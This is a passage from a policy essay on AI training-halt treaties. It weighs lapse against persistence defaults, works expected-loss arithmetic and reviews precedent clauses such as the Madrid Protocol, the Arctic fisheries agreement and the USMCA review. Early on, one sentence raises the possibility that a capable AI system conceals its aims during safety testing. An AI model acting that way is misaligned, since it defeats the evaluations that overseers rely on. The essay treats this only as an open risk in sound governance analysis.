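Under a lapse rule, those who want to restrict training have to win the argument again at every end date. Supporters of the rule consider this fair, because most countries allow a new technology unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Supporters of a persistence rule point to exceptions in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where companies have to demonstrate safety before they may proceed. Carlsmith thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a safety case.

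Neither developers nor critics can currently prove whether a much more capable system would conceal its aims during testing, so it matters a great deal which side bears the burden of proof. Opponents of open-ended halts therefore suspect that "until it is proven safe" would mean decades, or for ever. Carlsmith favours restraint but shares part of this worry, and warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total agreement among experts before lifting a halt, since waiting is also dangerous. Drafters could meet this objection by setting a standard that developers can realistically reach, while keeping the rule that a halt lasts until lifted.

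They would still have to decide who judges whether developers have reached it. In 1789, the first US Congress debated whether a law on import duties needed an end date. Some members thought it didn't, because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal, a problem Caron later called the reverse veto. James Madison also wanted an end date, and Congress included one.

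Laws without end dates are often less permanent than Gerry feared. Gersen notes that Congress passed a bankruptcy law in 1800 with a five-year term and repealed it after three. The next one, passed in 1841 with no end date, lasted only two years. But while a single legislature can usually find a majority to repeal a law once it becomes unpopular enough, lifting an international halt might need the consent of a rival power that benefits from the halt.

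### What if the halt goes on too long?

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each unnecessary year of a halt would lead to tens of millions of avoidable deaths and leave survivors poorer than they could have been. Carlsmith summarises a 2026 analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run delay should last a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safely. This can hold even if the risk from superintelligence starts at 99 percent, because the conclusion depends on how quickly further delay reduces that risk.

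Carlsmith objects to leaving out future generations, but thinks a similar calculation applies to civilisation as a whole. Carlsmith estimates that even without advanced AI, humanity faces about a 0.1 percent chance each year of a pandemic, nuclear war or other catastrophe that would destroy its future. A delay is then worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades. The estimate would change if the other threats grew during the halt, for example because existing AI made it easier to create biological weapons.

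A short initial term does not guarantee a short halt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what the government said would be three months. They never reopened, and the last German reactor closed in 2023.

But open-ended pauses sometimes end. In 1974, biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year a conference agreed on safety rules for resuming most of them. In 2014, the American government stopped funding research that could make some viruses more dangerous. It set no end date but lifted the pause three years later, when it adopted a new review procedure. A single profession or government controlled each of these pauses, however. The whaling moratorium, which a quarter of the members can keep in place, is a closer parallel to an international halt, and nobody has managed to lift it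 in 40 years.

A long halt might also entrench whoever runs it. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to monitor smaller groups of chips and eventually the work of individual researchers. Some critics think only something close to a world government could keep this up for decades, and that people might not be able to remove it afterwards. Carlsmith has a related worry, mainly about one country or joint project both enforcing the limits and controlling the most powerful AI. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one possible safeguard, along with transparency and independent oversight bodies.

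An end date would at least require the people in charge of the halt to ask for new consent. It would protect other states much less if the enforcer were already strong enough to punish any that refused. Ending the halt could also concentrate power, because the company or government that won the resulting race might become stronger than any inspectorate.

### What if training resumes too early?

The main argument for a persistence rule is that the parties can correct an unnecessary extension but may not be able to correct a premature end. If they learn in 2035 that they could safely have resumed training in 2032, they have lost three years but can still resume. If a developer trains a system in 2032 that nobody can control, a new halt will not restore the earlier situation. Even a controllable system could cause lasting harm if stolen, because thieves can copy a model and no conference could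 recall all the copies.

This argument assumes that the parties would lift the halt in 2035. If one power could still block them, an unnecessary extension might last much longer than three years, and people who died in the meantime would not benefit when the halt was finally lifted. Both mistakes are then partly irreversible, though extinction would be a far greater loss.

A halt that lasts until lifted also protects against a lapse that most parties do not want. New START was extended in 2021 only two days before it would have expired. Three of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers expired in March 2020, although the House of Representatives had voted to extend them. The Senate passed its own version by a large majority in May, but the two houses never agreed on a common text, so the powers were not renewed.

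If governments with access to the best evidence cannot agree that training is safe, their deadlock may itself be a reason for caution. It is a weak reason, though, because a government may hold out for concessions whatever it thinks of the risk.

### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the parties are deadlocked, so the default decides. Let p be the probability that resuming now would cause a catastrophe that a longer halt would have prevented, and let L be the loss from that catastrophe. Let D be the cost of extending the halt when there was no need to. The expected loss is p × L under a lapse rule and (1 − p) × D under a persistence rule. A persistence rule is therefore better when

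p × L > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (L + D).

Suppose L is the death of all 8 billion people now alive. D is 300 million deaths if an unnecessary extension lasts five years and safe superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time. The break-even probability is then 300 million divided by 8.3 billion, or 3.6 percent. If p is 5 percent, the expected loss is 400 million lives under a lapse rule and 285 million under a persistence rule, so persistence is better. If p is 2 percent, the expected losses are 160 million and 294 million, so a lapse is better.

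The answer changes completely with other assumptions about the two losses.

| Deaths if training resumes too early | Deaths from a needless five-year extension | A persistence rule is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 300 million | 3.6% |
| 8 billion | 30 million | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 300 million | 97% |
| 10 million | 30 million | 75% |

Two people could agree on everything about treaty design and still choose opposite defaults because they disagree about AI's harms and benefits. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction, and would prevent only a tenth of deaths, should prefer a persistence rule even if disaster is very unlikely. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is an accident that kills 10 million people, and expects AI to end disease, should prefer a lapse rule unless the accident is almost certain.

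Counting future generations strengthens the case for persistence. If L is the loss of humanity's whole future, and five years of delay expose that future to another 0.5 percent of risk from other causes, the break-even probability is about 0.5 percent. But the result also depends on how long an unnecessary extension would last. If the parties needed 20 years to lift the halt instead of five, the figure in the table's first row would rise from 3.6 to 13 percent. Supporters of a persistence rule therefore have good reason to want a workable procedure for lifting the halt.

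The calculation begins at deadlock, so it leaves out the default's earlier effects, such as states that might refuse to sign an open-ended halt, preparations that companies make before an end date, and concessions that governments extract in exchange for renewal.

### People who want no halt, and people who want no end

People who oppose any halt have reason to want the shortest possible term if a halt is adopted anyway. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026, argues against both an American pause and an international treaty modelled on the NPT. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect, and credits American protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own. It also argues that governments already under constant cyberattack will not give up advanced AI tools in the hope that others will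 punish an attacker. The article doesn't discuss how long a treaty should last, but on this view every extra year would leave the United States more exposed.

This is mainly an argument that a halt would not work, and someone could accept it while believing that superintelligence might kill everyone. If other developers would secretly build the dangerous system during the halt, a longer halt would not prevent the catastrophe. The probability p would then be close to zero, because it counts only catastrophes that waiting would prevent, and a lapse rule would be the better choice however large L was. Evidence about inspections could therefore change someone's preferred default without changing their view of AI's dangers.

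People at the other extreme would never permit some kinds of AI. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has argued that nobody should develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, which implies a halt with no condition for ending it. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. For someone who thinks such a system should never exist, continuing the ban has little or no downside, so the only advantage of an end date is that it might persuade more governments to sign.

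That exception could lead both camps to argue for the opposite of what they want. A supporter of a permanent ban might propose five years because no government would accept more. An opponent hoping to prevent any agreement might insist that only a permanent one is worth signing.

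## Which clauses combine an end date with protection against an accidental lapse?

Some treaties have an end date but continue past it unless somebody objects. Others have no end date but become easier to change after a set time. Drafters of a halt could borrow from both kinds, and from national rules on states of emergency, though each device can be abused.

### A ban that outlasts its review date

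In 1988, the states that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention to regulate mining there. Australia announced the next year that it would not sign, France sided with Australia, and the convention never took effect. Negotiators instead wrote a mining ban into the Madrid Protocol of 1991. The ban has no time limit, but an easier way to change it becomes available when a 50-year period ends in January 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the belief that the ban lasts for 50 years a "common misconception".

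Until then, lifting the ban requires the consent of every Consultative Party (a state with a vote on Antarctic affairs). After that, any of them can demand a review conference. Under Article 25, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), the conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, if that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The change takes effect once three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26.

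The mining ban also continues unless there is a binding legal regime on mining in force that includes an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable. Any proposal to change the ban must include such a regime. The parties therefore cannot drop the ban and hope to agree on a replacement later, which is what the United States and Russia did when START I expired.

The American government insisted on a withdrawal clause. If an adopted change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the whole Protocol two years later. Even if a conference adopted a change in 2048, no party could leave this way before 2053.

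A state that wanted to mine without any regulation could exploit the clause. If it was one of the original 26, it could vote for a change, refuse to ratify it, and then withdraw because the change had not taken effect. It would first need at least 19 others from that group to vote for the change. Supporters of the ban might foresee this and refuse to adopt any change, in which case no state could withdraw under the clause.

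The clause is useful for a halt because it requires the replacement to be in force before the old ceiling ends. A halt would need shorter periods, since five years is a very long time in AI. The clause is also untested. The parties reaffirmed the ban in 2016, but few companies were waiting for it to end, which makes a ban easier to keep.

### Renewal unless somebody objects

The fishing agreement that nine states and the European Union signed for the central Arctic Ocean in 2018 has an end date but doesn't need a vote to continue. It entered into force on 25 June 2021, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018), so its initial 16-year term runs to June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

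This protects the agreement against inattention, crowded diplomatic calendars and changes of government, because it renews unless a party objects. It does not protect against a party that wants the agreement to end, since one objection stops the renewal for all ten parties. Withdrawal on six months' notice, by contrast, releases only the party that withdraws.

The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, as published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, also allows a late objection. A written objection must arrive at least six months before the term ends, but a party may also object at the last meeting before expiry. The parties meet at least every two years, so that meeting could fall in the final weeks of the term, which would give the other parties almost no warning.

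Any one state can end the fishing agreement alone, but loosening its restrictions requires consensus at each step. The parties first set rules for small exploratory catches, then decide from the scientific evidence whether to negotiate a permanent fisheries body, and may allow some commercial fishing while they negotiate. A halt on AI training with the same rules would give a state impatient to resume training an incentive to end the halt rather than seek agreement on a controlled loosening.

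Drafters could correct this by raising the number of objections needed, for instance to ten in the earlier example of 20 states. The agreement's duty to provide an "effective transition" to any successor is also worth copying, but only if somebody has to prepare the transition by a set date. Expiry would be less abrupt in the Arctic than in AI, because the general law of the sea would still oblige the parties to cooperate on fishing, while no comparable law covers AI training.

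### Making each renewal harder

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) addresses the opposite danger, a temporary measure that never ends. Written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it proposes letting a government declare a state of emergency without legislative approval for a week or two at most. The legislature could then approve it by simple majority for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 percent majority, the following two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

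Ackerman had several reasons. Detaining people without the usual evidence does more harm the longer it lasts, and repeated votes can make emergency powers seem normal. A governing party can also use an emergency to win elections, so he lets ever smaller minorities block its extension. And a government that knows it will soon need opposition votes may use its powers more cautiously.

If 20 states renewed a halt each year on this pattern, they would need 11 votes the first time, then 12, 14 and 16. The smallest group able to block renewal would shrink from ten states to five. Compared with a constant requirement of 14 votes, the rule makes the halt easier to renew the first two times and harder the fourth. This suits governments that signed after a frightening accident and want to be sure of getting out, but it is a poor fit for a lasting danger, because chips and better training methods may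 make a lapse more harmful each year while renewal requires more votes.

The five states could demand large concessions for their votes. Ackerman also warned that a government that needs opposition support may be tempted to hide embarrassing facts. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The officials running a halt could similarly play down failed inspections to secure a renewal. Giving sceptical states seats on the supervising body would make that harder, but it might also let them see into their rivals' data centres.

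In South Africa's milder version, a simple majority can approve the first few months of an emergency, and each later extension of up to three months needs 60 percent. Ackerman thought this too weak for a country where one party held nearly two thirds of the seats. He also criticised Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency to last 90 days, with a single extension of 60 more. The emergency must then end even if the danger has not passed, which he thought would invite governments to break the law. New START, which also permitted only one extension, had the same weakness.

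A halt could also use the idea in reverse. It would continue by default, but the number of votes needed to lift it would fall each year, from 16 to 14, 12 and finally 11. This would prevent a small minority from keeping the halt in force for decades, as a minority can with the whaling moratorium. But opponents who expected to need fewer votes the next year would have little reason to compromise.

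### Meeting years before the deadline

The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) ends after 16 years unless all three governments extend it. They must consider an extension after six years, with ten left to run. Under the text in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), each head of government confirms in writing whether the country wants another 16 years. If any of them does not, ministers meet every year until the agreement expires, and the three governments can still extend it at any time.

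The arrangement was a compromise. The first Trump administration had proposed a five-year sunset clause, which Canada, Mexico and many American businesses opposed because it would make investment too uncertain.

The three governments used the clause for the first time on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico confirmed the extension, but the United States declined. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that all rights and obligations remain in effect. Under a plain six-year term, the American refusal would have ended the agreement that day.

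The refusing government also faced no immediate penalty, and it can refuse again every year until 2036. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) calls the procedure a success but says it is unfortunate that the talks became entangled with tariffs, migration, fentanyl and border security. In a halt, a power could likewise withhold its confirmation and ask for something new at each meeting.

After a public refusal, companies and rival governments would also know to start preparing for a lapse, which is a reason to hold the conference one or two years before the end date rather than ten. START I required an early meeting and still expired before its successor was ready, so an early meeting isn't enough by itself.

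### Inspections that never expire

Drafters can give different parts of a treaty different durations. The London Naval Treaty's rules on submarine warfare, for example, outlasted its limits on fleets. A halt treaty could similarly have an inspection chapter with no end date and a separate chapter of numerical limits that the parties must set again every few years.

Continuing inspections after the ceiling lapsed would protect the other parties when they need information most. Inspectors would still be in the data centres and could report whether anyone had started a large run. A government that could see its rival holding back would be less likely to start a run out of fear. The UN sanctions on North Korea did the reverse, making the limits permanent but the monitoring temporary.

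A state could still deprive the inspectors of funding by blocking their budget, so the budget would have to continue at its last agreed level. More seriously, a state that had resumed training could use its place in the inspection system to learn how its rivals built and ran their data centres. Companies would be less willing to accept inspections once nobody was limiting training in return. Some governments that would accept a five-year inspection chapter might refuse to sign a permanent one.

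### Short bridges and gradual endings

A *bridging extension* keeps the existing limits in force for a few months after the end date, so that governments close to agreement can finish negotiating. It helps in a deadlock only if it starts without a vote. Finke's two-year extension needs agreement, so the states that block a renewal could block it too, as happened to the six-month extension proposed for Iran in 2025. MIRI's drafts include one that starts without a vote, for emergency changes to the ceiling, but it lasts only 30 days.

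Supporters of a halt could abuse an automatic bridge by stalling until it took effect. If the treaty allowed any number of bridges, they could turn the end date into a persistence rule that no one had agreed to. Opponents might use the extra months to buy chips. Allowing only one bridge limits both abuses, but the bridge itself then ends on a fixed date.

Drafters can make that last date less abrupt by raising the ceiling in steps instead of removing it. If developers' computing capacity has grown a hundredfold during the halt, a first step that raises the ceiling tenfold lets them use only part of that growth. Other governments then have time to see what developers do with the extra computing power and to reconsider.

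The developers with the most chips would benefit first from each step. A power might also get everything it wanted from the first increase and then stop enforcing the rest of the halt. If the steps needed a vote, a blocking minority could freeze the ceiling at whichever level suited it best.

### A timetable for a five-year halt

Suppose a halt enters into force on 1 January 2028 with a five-year term and 20 parties, including two leading powers, A and B. Extending the halt requires 14 votes, as does freezing the ceiling during the later steps. The ceilings are illustrative.

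| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The halt begins, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per training run |
| 1 July 2031 | Each government states in writing whether it wants an extension |
| 1 October 2031 | The extension conference opens, with further sessions in April and October 2032 |
| 31 December 2032 | The five-year term ends |
| 1 January to 30 June 2033 | If there is no decision, the ceiling stays in place for six more months |
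| 1 July 2033 | The ceiling rises to 10²⁵ operations |
| 1 July 2034 | The ceiling rises to 10²⁶ operations |
| 1 July 2035 | The ceiling disappears |

Inspections have no end date. A state can leave the whole treaty on 12 months' notice. The other parties stay bound, but once a leading power leaves, any of them may stop complying with the ceiling.

### If the parties agree

At the first session, 16 states vote to extend the halt for five years. The decision takes effect at once, so the halt runs to 31 December 2037 and neither the bridge nor the steps are needed. The next conference opens on 1 October 2036.

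If the other clauses stayed the same but the extension took effect only after all 20 states had ratified it, they would have 15 months before the term ends and six more under the bridge. That may not be enough, because the Madrid Protocol, which also needed ratification by every original Consultative Party, took more than six years to enter into force. If one legislature had not voted by 30 June 2033, the ceiling would start to rise the next day, even though 16 governments had voted to keep it. Drafters could avoid this by letting the extension apply provisionally while legislatures consider it.

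### If the parties are deadlocked

This time, 11 states want to extend the halt and nine do not, and no state changes its vote at any of the three sessions. The original ceiling stays until 30 June 2033, the two increases follow, and the ceiling disappears two and a half years after the term ended. The table shows the outcome of the same votes if one clause of the treaty is different.

| Clause changed | Result |
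|---|---|
| The bridge needs 14 votes | The ceiling starts rising on 1 January 2033 |
| There are no steps | The ceiling disappears on 1 July 2033 |
| Inspections end with the five-year term | Inspectors leave on 31 December 2032, while a ceiling applies until mid-2035 |
| The first renewal lasts a year and needs only 11 votes, the second needs 12 | The halt is renewed to the end of 2033, and the bridge then begins |
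| The halt renews for five years unless ten states object | It continues to the end of 2037 |
| The ceiling stays until a replacement is in force | It continues indefinitely |

The number of objections needed to block renewal matters as much as the principle of automatic renewal. If one objection were enough, as in the Arctic, the nine opponents would stop the renewal and the bridge would begin. If it took ten, they would be one state short, and both camps would spend 2032 trying to win over the least committed supporter.

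The bridge and the steps also weaken the opponents' bargaining position, though they don't change who wins the vote. If the nine states refuse to renew, they get no increase for six months and only a limited one over the next two years. Supporters of the halt have less to fear from this than from a sudden end, so they should offer less to avoid it. The opponents would probably notice this when negotiating the treaty and might ask for a shorter first term in exchange.

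### If a leading power gives notice

After the first session, B decides it wants to resume training as soon as possible. It gives notice on 1 January 2032, so it is free to leave on 1 January 2033. In April, 15 of the other states vote to extend the halt to the end of 2037, and their decision binds everyone except B.

B has avoided both the bridge and the steps. It can start a run of any size on the day after the original term ends, and A may then do the same. The halt and its inspections formally remain in force for 19 states, but the two countries best able to train frontier systems no longer observe a ceiling. A treaty can't delay a determined power for longer than the notice period, whatever its other clauses provide for the end date.

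If the notice period were four months, as Finke recommends, B could wait until 1 September 2032 and still leave on 1 January 2033. The others would have eight months less warning in which to bargain with B or build up their own capacity. If instead a notice ended the treaty for everyone, as under the Washington Naval Treaty, the inspections would also end on 1 January 2033, and A could no longer check what B was doing.

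Two other changes would help the remaining parties. The treaty could apply the steps to a departing state, so that B's ceiling rose to 10²⁵ operations in January 2033 and to 10²⁶ a year later, then ended in 2035. Or it could keep B under inspection for two years after B withdrew. A would then know whether B had started a large run and would not have to assume that it had, though B would surely demand the same access to A.

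An exit clause like the Antarctic one would restrict B the most. B could leave only if the parties had adopted a change that had still not taken effect three years later. Here the extension took effect at once, so B would have no lawful way out in 2033. It would have to observe the ceiling or break it openly, and if it had expected this from the start, it might never have signed.
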